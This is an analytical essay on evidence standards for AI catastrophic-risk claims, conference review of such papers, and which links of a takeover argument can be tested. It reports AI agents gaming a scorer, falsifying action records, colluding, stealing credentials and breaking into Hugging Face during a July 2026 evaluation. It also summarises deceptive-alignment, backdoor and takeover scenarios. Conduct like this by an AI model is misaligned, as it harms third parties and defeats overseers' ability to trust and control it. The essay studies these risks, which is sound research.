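Navaie proposed his code in July 2026. He argues that safety research needs stricter standards than most AI research because it often tries to show that something will not happen. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests would be a success in most fields, but a safety researcher has to explain the other 0.1%. *Epistemic Norms* therefore asks for more evidence as the stakes of a claim rise:

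| Type of claim | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|
| Exploratory idea | Clearly labelled conjectures, a simple list of uncertainties, and any conflicts of interest |
| Result meant to guide research | An analysis plan made in advance, all results including failures, and materials for replication |
| Claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Independent replication or hostile testing, a report on attempts to break the method, an audit of uncertainties, and a record of anything withheld |
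| Claim that supports deployment or a government decision | All eight of the code's principles |

Navaie suggests that conferences accept papers with claims about catastrophic or deceptive failures, or claims that support deployment or government decisions, only if those claims meet the heavier requirements.

Suppose four doctoral students test a freely available model as an office assistant. It disables its shutdown command in 80 of 1,000 trials, and in none after they retrain it. They write that their method reduces the risk of losing control of more capable systems, so their paper now includes a claim about catastrophic failure.

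The audit of uncertainties would improve this paper. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the students can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. An assistant that received a million shutdown commands could still disable up to about 3,000 of them. This limit holds only if real use resembles the trials, so the students would also have to record that the model might recognise a trial and behave better during it.

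Researchers would also have to try to break their own method and report who the imagined attacker was, what that attacker could do and what counted as success. If they told the model that shutting down would destroy a colleague's work, and it disabled the shutdown command in 30 of 1,000 trials, they would have to limit their claim to ordinary shutdown commands. An ICML reviewer with several other papers to read might not think of that test.

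Independent checking is much harder to arrange. The students would need another team to repeat or attack their work, probably before they submitted it. The code is also unclear about what counts as independent checking. One option is to release materials designed for hostile testing. Under the summary of the scoring rules, this option requires both a clear protocol and evidence that somebody has used the materials, but under the detailed rules either one is enough. The students could meet the detailed rules by writing a protocol themselves, but to meet the summary they would need someone outside the team to use the materials. The code also requires researchers to name their funders, which conflicts with anonymous review, though a conference could keep that information from reviewers until after the decision.

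The larger problem is that the students could avoid most of these requirements by deleting the sentence about catastrophe. If they claimed only to have made this particular model easier to shut down, they would need only an analysis plan, full results and materials for replication. The code would therefore give authors a reason to leave catastrophe out of their papers. Navaie proposes a lottery to select some claims for independent checking, partly to stop laboratories from presenting strong claims as weaker ones. But the lottery covers only claims in the two most demanding categories, so it would not include the students' shortened paper.

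The code also burdens safety researchers more than others. A team that made the same assistant twice as good at office work would face none of these requirements. Navaie recognises that the cost could shut out researchers with little money. He suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on teams that try to refute prominent claims, and that outside checkers get free computing time.

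There is little evidence so far that the code would improve research, and Navaie himself calls it a proposal, not a validated intervention. In his pilot study of ten alignment papers, which he assessed alone, nine discussed their limitations seriously but none cited an independent check of its central claim. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, he reports near-zero scores for independent verification, but his published scores average about 0.6 out of 2 because papers could earn partial credit for strong internal checks.

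A conference that wanted to try it could start by asking for the audit of uncertainties and the report on attempts to break the method, since the students could produce both themselves. It could later reward independent replication with a badge on the paper, which Navaie also suggests.

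## What conference rules allow and how reviewers have applied them

NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI have no rule against papers about catastrophic AI risk, and their stated purposes are too broad to exclude such papers. The foundation that runs NeurIPS aims to encourage the exchange of research advances in AI and machine learning, mainly through an annual interdisciplinary conference. ICML describes itself as a gathering of professionals who want to advance machine learning. AAAI aims to improve scientific understanding of intelligent behaviour and how machines can produce it, and to promote the responsible use of AI.

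A theorem about shutdown fits all three descriptions. An argument that society may gradually stop needing people fits AAAI's best, because it is partly about responsible use. If NeurIPS excluded such an argument for not being a research advance, it would also have to exclude papers about copyright and privacy, which it asked for by name when it opened its position track in 2025. The more detailed rules on what a paper must contain and how reviewers should judge it matter more than these descriptions.

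### Rules for technical papers

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. The ACM group that Critch and Krueger quoted had asked for something similar in 2018. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021, and ICML later based its guidelines on that checklist. In the 2023 guidelines, ICML asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, and gave disinformation, privacy and fairness as examples. It also told reviewers to take the guidelines into account.

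A reviewer therefore could not object to a paragraph on loss of control merely because it was about society. But ICML's examples are all present harms, and a closing paragraph about consequences in a technical paper is very different from a paper entirely about them.

ICML had no position track in 2023, so a paper that was entirely about consequences had to meet the same criteria as any other. *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper, whines on twitter* (2023), a thread on a Reddit forum that mocks fears of an AI takeover, quotes those criteria. Submissions could be theoretical or empirical, and ICML wanted reviewers to judge results on how far they were "objectively established" and/or on their potential scientific and technological impact.

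The words "and/or" gave a lot of discretion to the people applying the rule. Under the same rule, one area chair could accept a paper with no proof or experiment because its argument might change what the field works on, and another could reject it for lacking established results.

### Rules for position papers

In its first call for position papers, in 2024, ICML told reviewers to ask whether a submission offered "a compelling perspective that warrants greater exposure" in the field, whether or not they agreed with it. The review criteria required a paper to state a position on machine learning, support it with reasoning and evidence, show that the topic was important, be likely to start a constructive discussion, be well written, and discuss the relevant literature. ICML promised to select accepted position papers for talks at the same rate as ordinary papers.

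Suppose an author argues that companies should stop letting AI agents manage their own computing power because such agents might one day escape human control. A reviewer who puts the chance of that at one in a million should still recommend accepting the paper if they find it clear, well supported and likely to start a useful argument. In the main track, the same reviewer would have to identify what the author had discovered, and the paper might not contain a discovery.

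The position track is also the only place where ICML invites authors to argue about research priorities. Its 2024 examples of suitable positions included an argument for or against a particular priority. Someone who thinks the field should spend a tenth of its effort on preventing loss of control, or none, can submit a paper arguing for that.

ICML has since changed the criteria twice, and NeurIPS took over most of the 2025 version for its own track:

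| Track | Number of criteria | Points that affect catastrophic-risk papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | Six | Suggested subjects include the concerns of "the AI/AGI safety community" |
| ICML 2025 | Seven | No mention of the safety community; controversial topics welcome; compulsory section on opposing views |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Seven | Suggested subjects include destructive uses of AI by governments and the military; section on opposing views optional |
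| ICML 2026 | Eight | Positions must be falsifiable; authors must explain who should do what |

ICML removed a line that had named both the safety community and the AI ethics community. The removal is weak evidence that ICML had lost interest in the safety community, since the line was not only about safety and ICML published the paper on gradual disempowerment that same year.

The section on opposing views probably does the most to improve catastrophic-risk papers. ICML asks authors to answer a viable opposing position in the main text, where reviewers will read it. An author who claims that a superintelligence would copy itself before anyone could switch it off would have to answer the objection by Richards and colleagues that it would still need people to supply its chips and energy.

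The word "falsifiable", which ICML introduced in 2026, is harder to apply. Taken literally, it would exclude much of what position tracks publish, since no experiment can refute the view that researchers owe something to future generations. ICML listed "a value statement" among acceptable positions in 2024 and 2025 but dropped that example in 2026. Reviewers will probably read the rule loosely and ask what evidence would change the author's mind. Anyone who writes that AI is likely to cause human extinction should have an answer ready. They should also make a specific recommendation. A general warning to be careful would score badly, because ICML now wants readers to finish a position paper knowing which steps to take and who should take them.

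The instruction to disregard agreement protects authors less than it seems to. A reviewer who finds the idea of an AI takeover absurd is not allowed to mark a paper down for being wrong, but can still say that it fails to show the topic is timely or is unlikely to lead to constructive discussion. Both judgements depend partly on how real the reviewer thinks the danger is. An area chair would have to notice that a low score for timeliness reflected disagreement. In 2024 ICML gave position papers only to reviewers who had volunteered for them, which may have helped, because those reviewers are less likely to reject a paper for arguing a position.

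In *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025) explained why they were starting the track, which they chaired. Many people now used methods from NeurIPS, often where the stakes were high, and the chairs wanted its researchers to discuss the effects. They suggested subjects such as copyright, the environmental impact of training and the choice of benchmarks, and encouraged topics the community had not yet discussed. They did not list extinction, but an author could reasonably have read their call for new topics as including it.

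NeurIPS asked only that a position paper's title state the position, without adopting ICML's rule that it begin with "Position". This matters for the worry about borrowed authority, because a journalist who came across a NeurIPS paper called "AI Will Escape Human Control" would have to open it to learn that it was an argument.

### The Ngo paper's rejection at ICML

In 2023 ICML had to decide whether to accept a paper that argued, in machine learning terms, that AI poses a catastrophic risk. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) complained that most earlier writing on the danger relied on abstract concepts and engaged little with how companies train AI. They asked whether the argument still worked when restated in terms of current methods.

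Ngo and colleagues assumed that a company trains a large neural network on text and perhaps images, then improves it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the system's outputs and training makes the kinds of behaviour they prefer more likely. They argued that a sufficiently capable system trained this way could go wrong in three stages.

It would start by exploiting the judges' mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. People can catch a trick like that once they know about it. But a more capable system might have what Ngo and colleagues call situational awareness, meaning that it knows and uses facts about itself and its circumstances, such as how people train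 and test it. It could then cheat only when nobody was likely to notice.

The system would also acquire goals that carry over to new situations, and some of those goals would be wrong. Langosco and colleagues, who ran the misplaced-coin experiment, also trained an agent to collect keys and open boxes in an environment with more boxes than keys. When they later supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Ngo and colleagues expected advanced systems to develop goals covering much longer periods and larger scales than that agent's.

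A system with such goals would have reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. If it understood its own training, it would also have a reason to earn high ratings, because people deploy systems that score well and training changes those systems less. It would behave well until deployment and then stop. Ngo and colleagues, following earlier writers, call this deceptive alignment. More training might not fix it, because the wrong goal would be producing the good behaviour, so high ratings would reinforce that goal.

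Some of these stages had much more evidence than others. Researchers had seen many cases of simple reward hacking, but nobody had seen an AI system hide a long-term goal from its trainers. Ngo and colleagues acknowledged that existing systems did not yet clearly show the properties they described. Later experiments have tested parts of the argument.

The authors say ICML rejected the paper despite favourable reviews. In a tweet quoted in the Reddit thread, Ngo wrote that ICML allowed position papers but had called the paper's key concerns too "speculative" and the paper "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". ICML has not published its decision, so only the authors' account is available.

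If Ngo's account is accurate, the decision had some basis in the rules. The phrase "objectively established" comes from ICML's criteria, and area chairs and program chairs may overrule reviewers. But the criteria also allowed reviewers to consider potential impact. If a conference allows position papers but requires them to have established technical results, it will accept very few.

A chair could answer that ICML had only one standard that year and had to apply it to everyone. The paper's potential impact also depended on whether its forecast was right, which no reviewer could establish. This argument is serious, and it is also a good reason for a separate track with its own criteria.

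The person who started the Reddit thread thought the paper clearly failed because it was neither theoretical nor empirical. One commenter found it strange that people who write such papers never seemed to make a serious effort to publish in philosophy or ethics journals. This paper's premises, however, are about RLHF and how neural networks generalise, and a philosophy journal would have had trouble finding a referee who could tell whether Ngo and colleagues had described them correctly.

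### What changed before ICLR accepted it

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) published a revised version under the same title at ICLR. ICLR had no separate position track, so the paper appeared in the ordinary proceedings. They had posted an earlier version in February 2023, while ICML was reviewing submissions. That version may differ in places from the text ICML's reviewers read, but comparing it with the ICLR version gives a good idea of how the paper developed.

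The abstract of the ICLR version is more cautious. The February 2023 abstract said the paper would outline how misaligned systems "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world". The Reddit thread mentions a tweet suggesting that this line had not helped the paper's chances at ICML. The ICLR abstract omits the line and instead presents the paper as a study of how technically difficult it is to give hypothetical advanced systems the right goals.

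Ngo and colleagues also moved their takeover scenarios to an appendix. The February version has a section on how misaligned systems could gain power. In one scenario, AI assistants manipulate their users and take over more and more decisions until they effectively control large corporations. In the other, AI systems design new weapons, use hacking or persuasion to get into factories that could make them, and threaten or attack people with them. The section ends by calling the loss of control "an existential threat to humanity".

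The ICLR version is less vivid, but its main text still discusses catastrophe and calls deploying power-seeking systems an unacceptable risk. It also adds an argument that misaligned systems would gain power at humanity's expense, partly because people would try to disable them, which would give the systems a reason to disempower people first.

In the February version, they had anticipated the complaint that ICML apparently made, writing that some readers might find their approach "too speculative to be productive". They replied that engineers understand the principles behind bridges and dams, whereas nobody can yet verify how a neural network will behave, so informal reasoning has to fill the gap. They added that energy, evolutionary fitness and computation were all informal ideas before scientists made them precise. This historical argument is weak because many other informal ideas came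 to nothing, and the successes do not help a reviewer judge whether this one will succeed. In the ICLR version, they dropped the historical examples and stated plainly that the paper mainly offers conceptual analysis of existing findings.

Other changes made the argument easier to check. Under the February 2023 definition, a system had an internally represented goal if it consistently chose its behaviour by predicting whether this would lead to outcomes it favoured. The ICLR definition requires a system to represent features of the world that it could influence, represent predictions about which actions would lead to which outcomes, and consistently use both to pursue the outcomes it favours. Researchers could in principle look inside a network for each of these three parts.

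The revised paper also has more evidence. Ngo and colleagues cite newer experiments, including one in which language models trained to score highly in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. They also ran two small tests of their own on GPT-4:

- They asked it questions about its own architecture and training, which other researchers had written to measure situational awareness. GPT-4 got 85% right. Earlier results from such questions had been inconclusive.
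- They showed it news articles and asked whether each could have been part of its original training data. It was right every time. According to the authors, it could still use other clues in an article when they removed the explicit dates.

The second test matters because a deceptive system would need to know when training was over. But recognising that an article is too recent is much easier than telling a safety test from real use, and the paper notes that it tested only the easier task. The first test shows that GPT-4 could answer questions about itself, but not that it used this knowledge to decide how to behave. Neither test measures goals or power-seeking. The new results therefore support one part of the argument but do not address its most disputed steps.

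Review did not remove every flaw. The ICLR version cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game as showing that theoretical agents disable their off switches, but the game also shows when a robot that is unsure what people want will leave the switch alone.

By Ngo's account, ICML called the paper unpublishable without more established technical work. ICLR later published it with only a little added. The clearer definitions and calmer abstract may have persuaded the reviewers. The timing may also have mattered, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and prominent researchers signed the statement on extinction in May.

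Luck may also explain why the paper was rejected once and then accepted. In 2021 NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Since the committees accepted only about a quarter of papers, each would have rejected roughly half of those the other accepted. A rejection followed by an acceptance is therefore quite normal for a paper on any subject. The case shows that reviewers at a leading conference could accept a catastrophic-risk argument under ordinary rules, but not how often they would.

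### Gradual disempowerment at ICML 2025

By the time Kulveit and colleagues submitted their paper on gradual disempowerment, ICML had a track for papers that argue a position. Ngo and colleagues had mentioned in passing that many alignment researchers worried less about a sudden takeover than about a slow erosion of human control, but their version of that erosion still involved AI systems with the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen without any sudden jump in AI ability, and even if each system appeared to do what its users wanted.

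The argument starts from why institutions serve people. People have some direct control through voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions also need people to function. A company needs workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas. A government that neglects its citizens for too long risks strikes, lost revenue and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did most of the work and guarded the government, and taxes from AI companies funded it, the government would have much less reason to keep its citizens content, and their votes might achieve little.

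The loss could happen without anyone intending harm. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to a cheaper competitor, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist in the others. People who earn less have less political influence, and without that influence they can't pass laws to protect their income. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think the loss could become permanent.

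The paper suits the 2025 criteria well in most respects. It states its position in the title, its subject is obviously important if the argument is right, and it draws on economics and politics that the field rarely discusses. It supports its position by reasoning about how institutions work, which ICML allows because it asks for evidence only "where appropriate". The paper fits less well with ICML's description of a position paper as an argument about what should be done, because its title warns of a danger without recommending anything, although the paper does call for technical and political research on the problem. Under the 2026 criteria, it would also have to say who should take which steps.

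Some of the more useful criticism came from LessWrong, where many readers already take catastrophic risk seriously. One commenter on the post announcing *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) there doubted that AI-run companies could take over the economy without making anybody rich. Shareholders, taxpayers or corrupt politicians would surely collect some of the money, the commenter argued, and could then decide what the economy produced. The commenter also did not expect AI-generated media to fool everyone about the state of the world, but admitted that these objections were "very far from airtight".

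This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. If a few thousand shareholders kept their power while eight billion people lost theirs, some humans would still be in charge. The objection is weaker against the claim that the result would be an existential catastrophe, because Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as one. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that the future would differ from the one in their paper and still argue that it would be irreversible and terrible.

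Commenters on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), a LessWrong post about the paper, disagreed with it in other ways. One called gradual disempowerment a problem but not an existential threat by itself. Another thought it acceptable for humans to lose power if a better and smarter system replaced them. More evidence about the economy would not settle the second disagreement, which is about what people should value.

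The comments are some evidence that the paper met ICML's criterion of discussion potential, because the people who made them had engaged with the argument and did not believe particular steps in it.

The paper's later publicity supports the worry about how outsiders use a conference's authority. In the abstract, Kulveit and colleagues write that AI "can" undermine human influence. Wilbin interviewed one of them, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, for a podcast in August 2025. According to the episode's introduction, the paper argues that humans "will lose control" through economic obsolescence, political marginalisation and cultural change. Podcast listeners may never see the more careful wording that ICML's reviewers assessed.

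### Acceptance rates and what a rejection means

The first NeurIPS position track accepted about 8% of submissions, compared with 24.5% in the main track. With acceptance rates that low, supporters of catastrophic-risk papers should be careful about taking a rejection from a position track as a sign of prejudice, and critics should be careful about taking it as proof of poor work.

Suppose ten good catastrophic-risk papers were among the 496 position-track submissions that remained after withdrawals and early checks, and the organisers treated them like the others. If each had an 8% chance of acceptance, the probability that all ten were rejected would be 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. At the main track's acceptance rate, it would be about 6%. Ten rejections would therefore be suspicious in the main track but unsurprising in the position track.

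The position-track chairs deliberately accepted few papers. They rejected some excellent ones that required specialised knowledge, which might have limited discussion, and others that were too technical. These criteria could have hurt a paper on the game theory of shutdown and helped a readable one on extinction, so their overall effect on papers about existential and catastrophic risk from AI is unclear.

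Many reviewers failed to finish their work or stopped responding, and the chairs had to find emergency replacements to get at least three reviews for each paper. NeurIPS had also replaced the usual author rebuttal with a survey, because research suggested that rebuttals could be biased and expose reviewers to bullying. Authors could report in the survey that a reviewer had misunderstood their argument, and the chairs say they read the answers, but there was no ordinary exchange with the reviewer, which is a particular disadvantage for a paper that consists entirely of an argument.

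In 2026 the NeurIPS position track received 969 submissions. A new rule required people to write their papers themselves and use AI only for small changes such as copy-editing. NeurIPS (2026) checked submissions with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text was written by AI. The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review and asked for proof, such as earlier drafts, that another 123 had followed the rule.

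The three chairs automatically rejected a paper if Pangram flagged at least 90% of it as AI-generated. The threshold was 80% for some authors who had submitted several papers alone or already had another paper rejected, and 50% for authors who had denied using AI or declared nothing. The thresholds did not depend on a paper's subject, so the fact that one chair, Seth Lazar, would prioritize the risks of existing systems is no reason to suspect the rejections were biased.

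Some position papers that ICML accepted in 2026 are relevant to catastrophic risk without being mainly about it. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three aims that researchers call alignment: making a system do its task reliably, making it behave with good social judgement, and preventing AI from taking over. It argues that progress on one aim can undermine another. The paper treats preventing a takeover as an ordinary research aim, and a reader can accept the distinction without believing that a takeover is likely.

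According to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026), that year's award for outstanding position paper went to Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, who argued that methods for stopping AI models from producing harmful text can also be used for censorship and manipulation. They mention Chinese companies that filter political content and Elon Musk's public efforts to steer the answers of his chatbot, Grok. Their concern is that people will deliberately misuse AI systems that follow instructions, whereas Ngo and colleagues worried about systems that disobey. If Ball and Hackemann are right, a catastrophic-risk paper that proposes a safety method should take into account that the method itself can do harm.

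These examples show that ICML's track is open to the subject and to papers that complicate it. They can't show whether catastrophic-risk papers do better or worse than others, because we don't know how many were submitted, and ICML and NeurIPS do not normally name the papers they reject.

### A restriction outside the conferences

Researchers now have fewer places to publish a rejected position paper. AI researchers usually post their work on arXiv, a free online archive, without waiting for peer review. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section announced that it would take position papers and review articles only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Workshop acceptance is generally not enough. arXiv said its volunteer moderators were receiving far too many such papers, partly because AI had made them quick and easy to write. It also said that it had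 never officially promised to take these papers and had accepted good ones at the moderators' discretion.

Ngo and colleagues posted their paper on arXiv in 2022, and Kulveit and colleagues posted theirs in January 2025, so both papers had readers there before any conference accepted them. Under the new practice, moderators would probably have rejected both at that stage. Both groups could still have used LessWrong or their own websites, but they would have missed researchers who look for new work mainly on arXiv. One area chair's decision can therefore now delay an argument's appearance on arXiv, where the field is most likely to see it.

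arXiv's restriction applies to position papers on any subject, but not to ordinary research papers. Researchers with a theorem or an experiment on loss of control can still post their paper when they finish it, which gives people who worry about catastrophe another reason to attach their argument to a technical result.

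## Whether the risk claims can be tested

ICML now asks for falsifiable positions, but the claim that AI could permanently end human control is hard to falsify. Nobody can run the catastrophe as an experiment, and another year without a catastrophe proves little. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, most of which Ngo and colleagues set out. In their account, a system learns to game its training signal, recognises its own situation, acquires goals that nobody intended and seeks power to pursue them. For a catastrophe to follow, the system must also gain so much power that humanity cannot reverse the outcome.

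Each of these links needs its own kind of evidence:

| Link | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the training signal | Capable systems score highly through tricks their designers did not want, and penalties make the tricks subtler | Cheating becomes rarer as systems improve, even on tasks that honest work can't solve |
| Recognising its situation | A system works out unprompted that it is in a test and behaves differently | Behaviour stays the same when researchers change only the signs of a test |
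| Unintended goals | A system pursues the same unwanted outcome in many new settings | The behaviour disappears with the particular reward or instruction that produced it |
| Seeking power | Systems with different goals gather access they don't need for the task and resist shutdown | Systems leave spare access alone and accept shutdown |
| Irreversible success | In exercises, systems keep running despite determined efforts to stop them | Defenders keep winning such exercises against more capable systems |

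Gradual disempowerment is another route to catastrophe, and it does not require a system with unintended goals. Testing that argument would mean tracking other quantities, such as the share of government revenue that comes from taxing people's work.

### Gaming the score

Most of the cheating that Ngo and colleagues could cite was minor. Besides the simulated claw, they mentioned language models that learned to write text that a scoring program rated highly but people rated badly, and anyone who read the text could see the problem.

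A much larger case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent (a copy of a model working on its own) had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this traffic was about how to fool the program that scored them. About 700 agents then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company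 that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any answer obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer.

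This is strong evidence for the first link. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

It is less clear whether developers can train the habit out. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF and board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures on AI takeover in 2026. According to the introduction to the published text, he argues that systems penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, provides a little evidence on the other side, quoting an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed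 out of it. But more than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack.

### Recognising a test

For the second link, Ngo and colleagues offered as evidence their own tests on GPT-4 and a few anecdotes. In one anecdote, an early version of GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told a person it needed help with an online "are you human?" puzzle because of poor eyesight. They acknowledged that some of their examples used prompts that encouraged a model to reason about itself, whereas the worrying case is a system that uses knowledge about itself without being prompted.

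Recognising a test requires little understanding. Ngo and colleagues also cite a 2001 experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards.

Language models have since become better at telling tests from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both and asked which were which. The best model did far better than chance, though not as well as people.

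The agents in the July incident used knowledge of their situation without anyone asking them to. They had read the ExploitGym paper and reasoned about what its scorer would check. At least 20% of the agents METR studied were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained false entries, although METR found only small trials of the technique.

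The systems' knowledge was patchy, and they were wrong about the scorer. They also made little effort to hide their written reasoning, which METR could read. In the cases METR saw, the reasoning about tampering was always about fooling an automated scorer, never people. The incident therefore doesn't show that these systems behave well only when they expect a person to be watching. A better test would give one model the same task with and without signs of an evaluation and compare what it does.

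### Finding a goal

Goals are harder to observe than cheating because different goals can produce the same behaviour. An agent that breaks into a company to raise its score might have a lasting goal of scoring highly, or it might just have a habit of trying everything when a task seems impossible.

In 2022 the best evidence for unintended goals came from small simulated agents, like the one that kept collecting useless keys. Ngo and colleagues left open how far existing networks had internal goals, and argued only that networks would come to have more of them. They later added to their paper a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, with the calendar date signalling which situation they were in. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. This shows that such behaviour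 can persist, but not that it would arise by itself.

Some agents in the July incident gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help other agents cheat, which we would not expect from agents that simply wanted a high score. One was reluctant to stop its work early until another agent urged it to keep its promise because the information would "save" hundreds of others.

Nobody had assigned the agents the goal of helping each other cheat, so training may have produced it unintentionally. But many of the volunteers reasoned that their own score was already lost, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have been collaborating where the designers did not want them to. Training had an unintended effect under both explanations, but only the first suggests a goal that would persist in very different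 situations.

An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. For a more thorough test, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour goes away. If agents stopped helping each other cheat once the examples of teamwork were removed, the case for a broader goal would be weaker.

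METR could not do this in July because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope, and the investigators had no access to the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers. Outsiders therefore can't currently run the most important experiment for the third link on the system that matters most.

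### Access, resources and shutdown

Ngo and colleagues' evidence for power-seeking consisted of theorems, text-based games and models' statements about themselves. They cited a study by Perez and colleagues, which found that larger models and those with more RLHF were more likely to express a desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals. Such statements are weak evidence of how a model would act.

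The July agents did acquire resources. They obtained other people's login details, administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems and unauthorised access to the internet, and they recruited each other into large projects.

But these agents seem to have sought access mainly to fool the scorer. One leading agent appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to the ExploitGym targets. Others volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. After Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents noted this and waited. The wider activity continued, however, and OpenAI told METR that agents had compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure between 13 and 19 July.

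According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, he thinks the incident went almost the same way an attempted takeover would. The two main differences it lists are that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. These differences are large, because agents that wanted a better score could have achieved everything they wanted and left humanity in charge.

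### The link that no experiment reaches

Nobody has observed the fifth link, and if it happened, there might be no survivors to report it. Researchers can only measure the abilities a takeover would need. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of an earlier METR assessment, reports that agents inside four large AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (copies running without permission) but could not have made them very robust against a determined effort to shut them down.

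The agents lost in July, but nobody had planned that outcome. Many stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR thinks an outside process probably caused this. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been aware of the attack. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, halted the evaluations and linked them to the attack on Hugging Face the next day.

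A worried reader can point out that a week passed in July before OpenAI noticed. A sceptic can reply that the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, and that stopping those runs stopped the agents. Both points are true, but we can't tell from them how a contest with a far more capable system would end.

### Simpler explanations

Sceptics can explain much of the incident without assuming that an AI system wanted power. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and large budgets, and let them share a system that did not isolate its users. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it was testing hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that models were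 breaking out of their test environments.

In a related explanation, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls the attack accidental and suspects the key is that it happened while OpenAI was training a new model. Training rewards a model for results, so a model that tries every available route may be doing what the rewards encourage.

These explanations cover how the agents got out and why they kept trying. They don't undermine the evidence for the first link, that training rewards behaviour nobody wanted. They also don't undermine METR's finding, from the agents' own reasoning, that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. But a reviewer could reasonably reject a paper that treated the incident as predictive of ordinary use, where tasks are usually possible and the filters are on.

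Words such as "deceive" are also hard to test because they make a claim about an agent's purpose. METR writes that agents expressed "great excitement" on finding the message board, and the agents themselves wrote of altruism and sacrifice. Language models learn from human writing, so such words may be a matter of style. A more careful report would say that an agent's record showed one command while the computer ran another, which any reader with the data could check.

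Some stronger words, such as "deceptive", may still be justified. METR describes an agent that used stolen login details to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding label, and calls this straightforwardly deceptive. The false label, the malicious code and the written plan together are better evidence of purpose than any one alone. An author can publish all three so that reviewers can judge whether the word is justified.

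METR's account also has limits. METR had six days to review more than a thousand very long records, so it left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR warned that the copies made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and might have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

OpenAI also set the dates that METR could examine, could remove non-public information from the report, and limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. A commenter on LessWrong argued that outside investigators should have the kind of access and editorial independence that transport accident investigators have. Conference reviewers would object that other researchers cannot reanalyse the full data.

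### From the links to the whole

Stronger evidence for an early link normally raises the estimated probability of the whole catastrophe, but nobody can yet calculate by how much. Suppose each of the five links has a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If experiments showed that the first two hold, it would rise to 12.5%.

Suppose instead that the last link has a chance of only one in 1,000, while the other four stay at 50%. The chain's probability then starts at about one in 16,000, and the same experiments raise it to one in 4,000. The risk becomes four times as large in both cases, but it rises by about nine percentage points in the first and less than 0.02 points in the second. We can't learn from the experiments which case we are in, because that depends on the last link, which nobody has observed.

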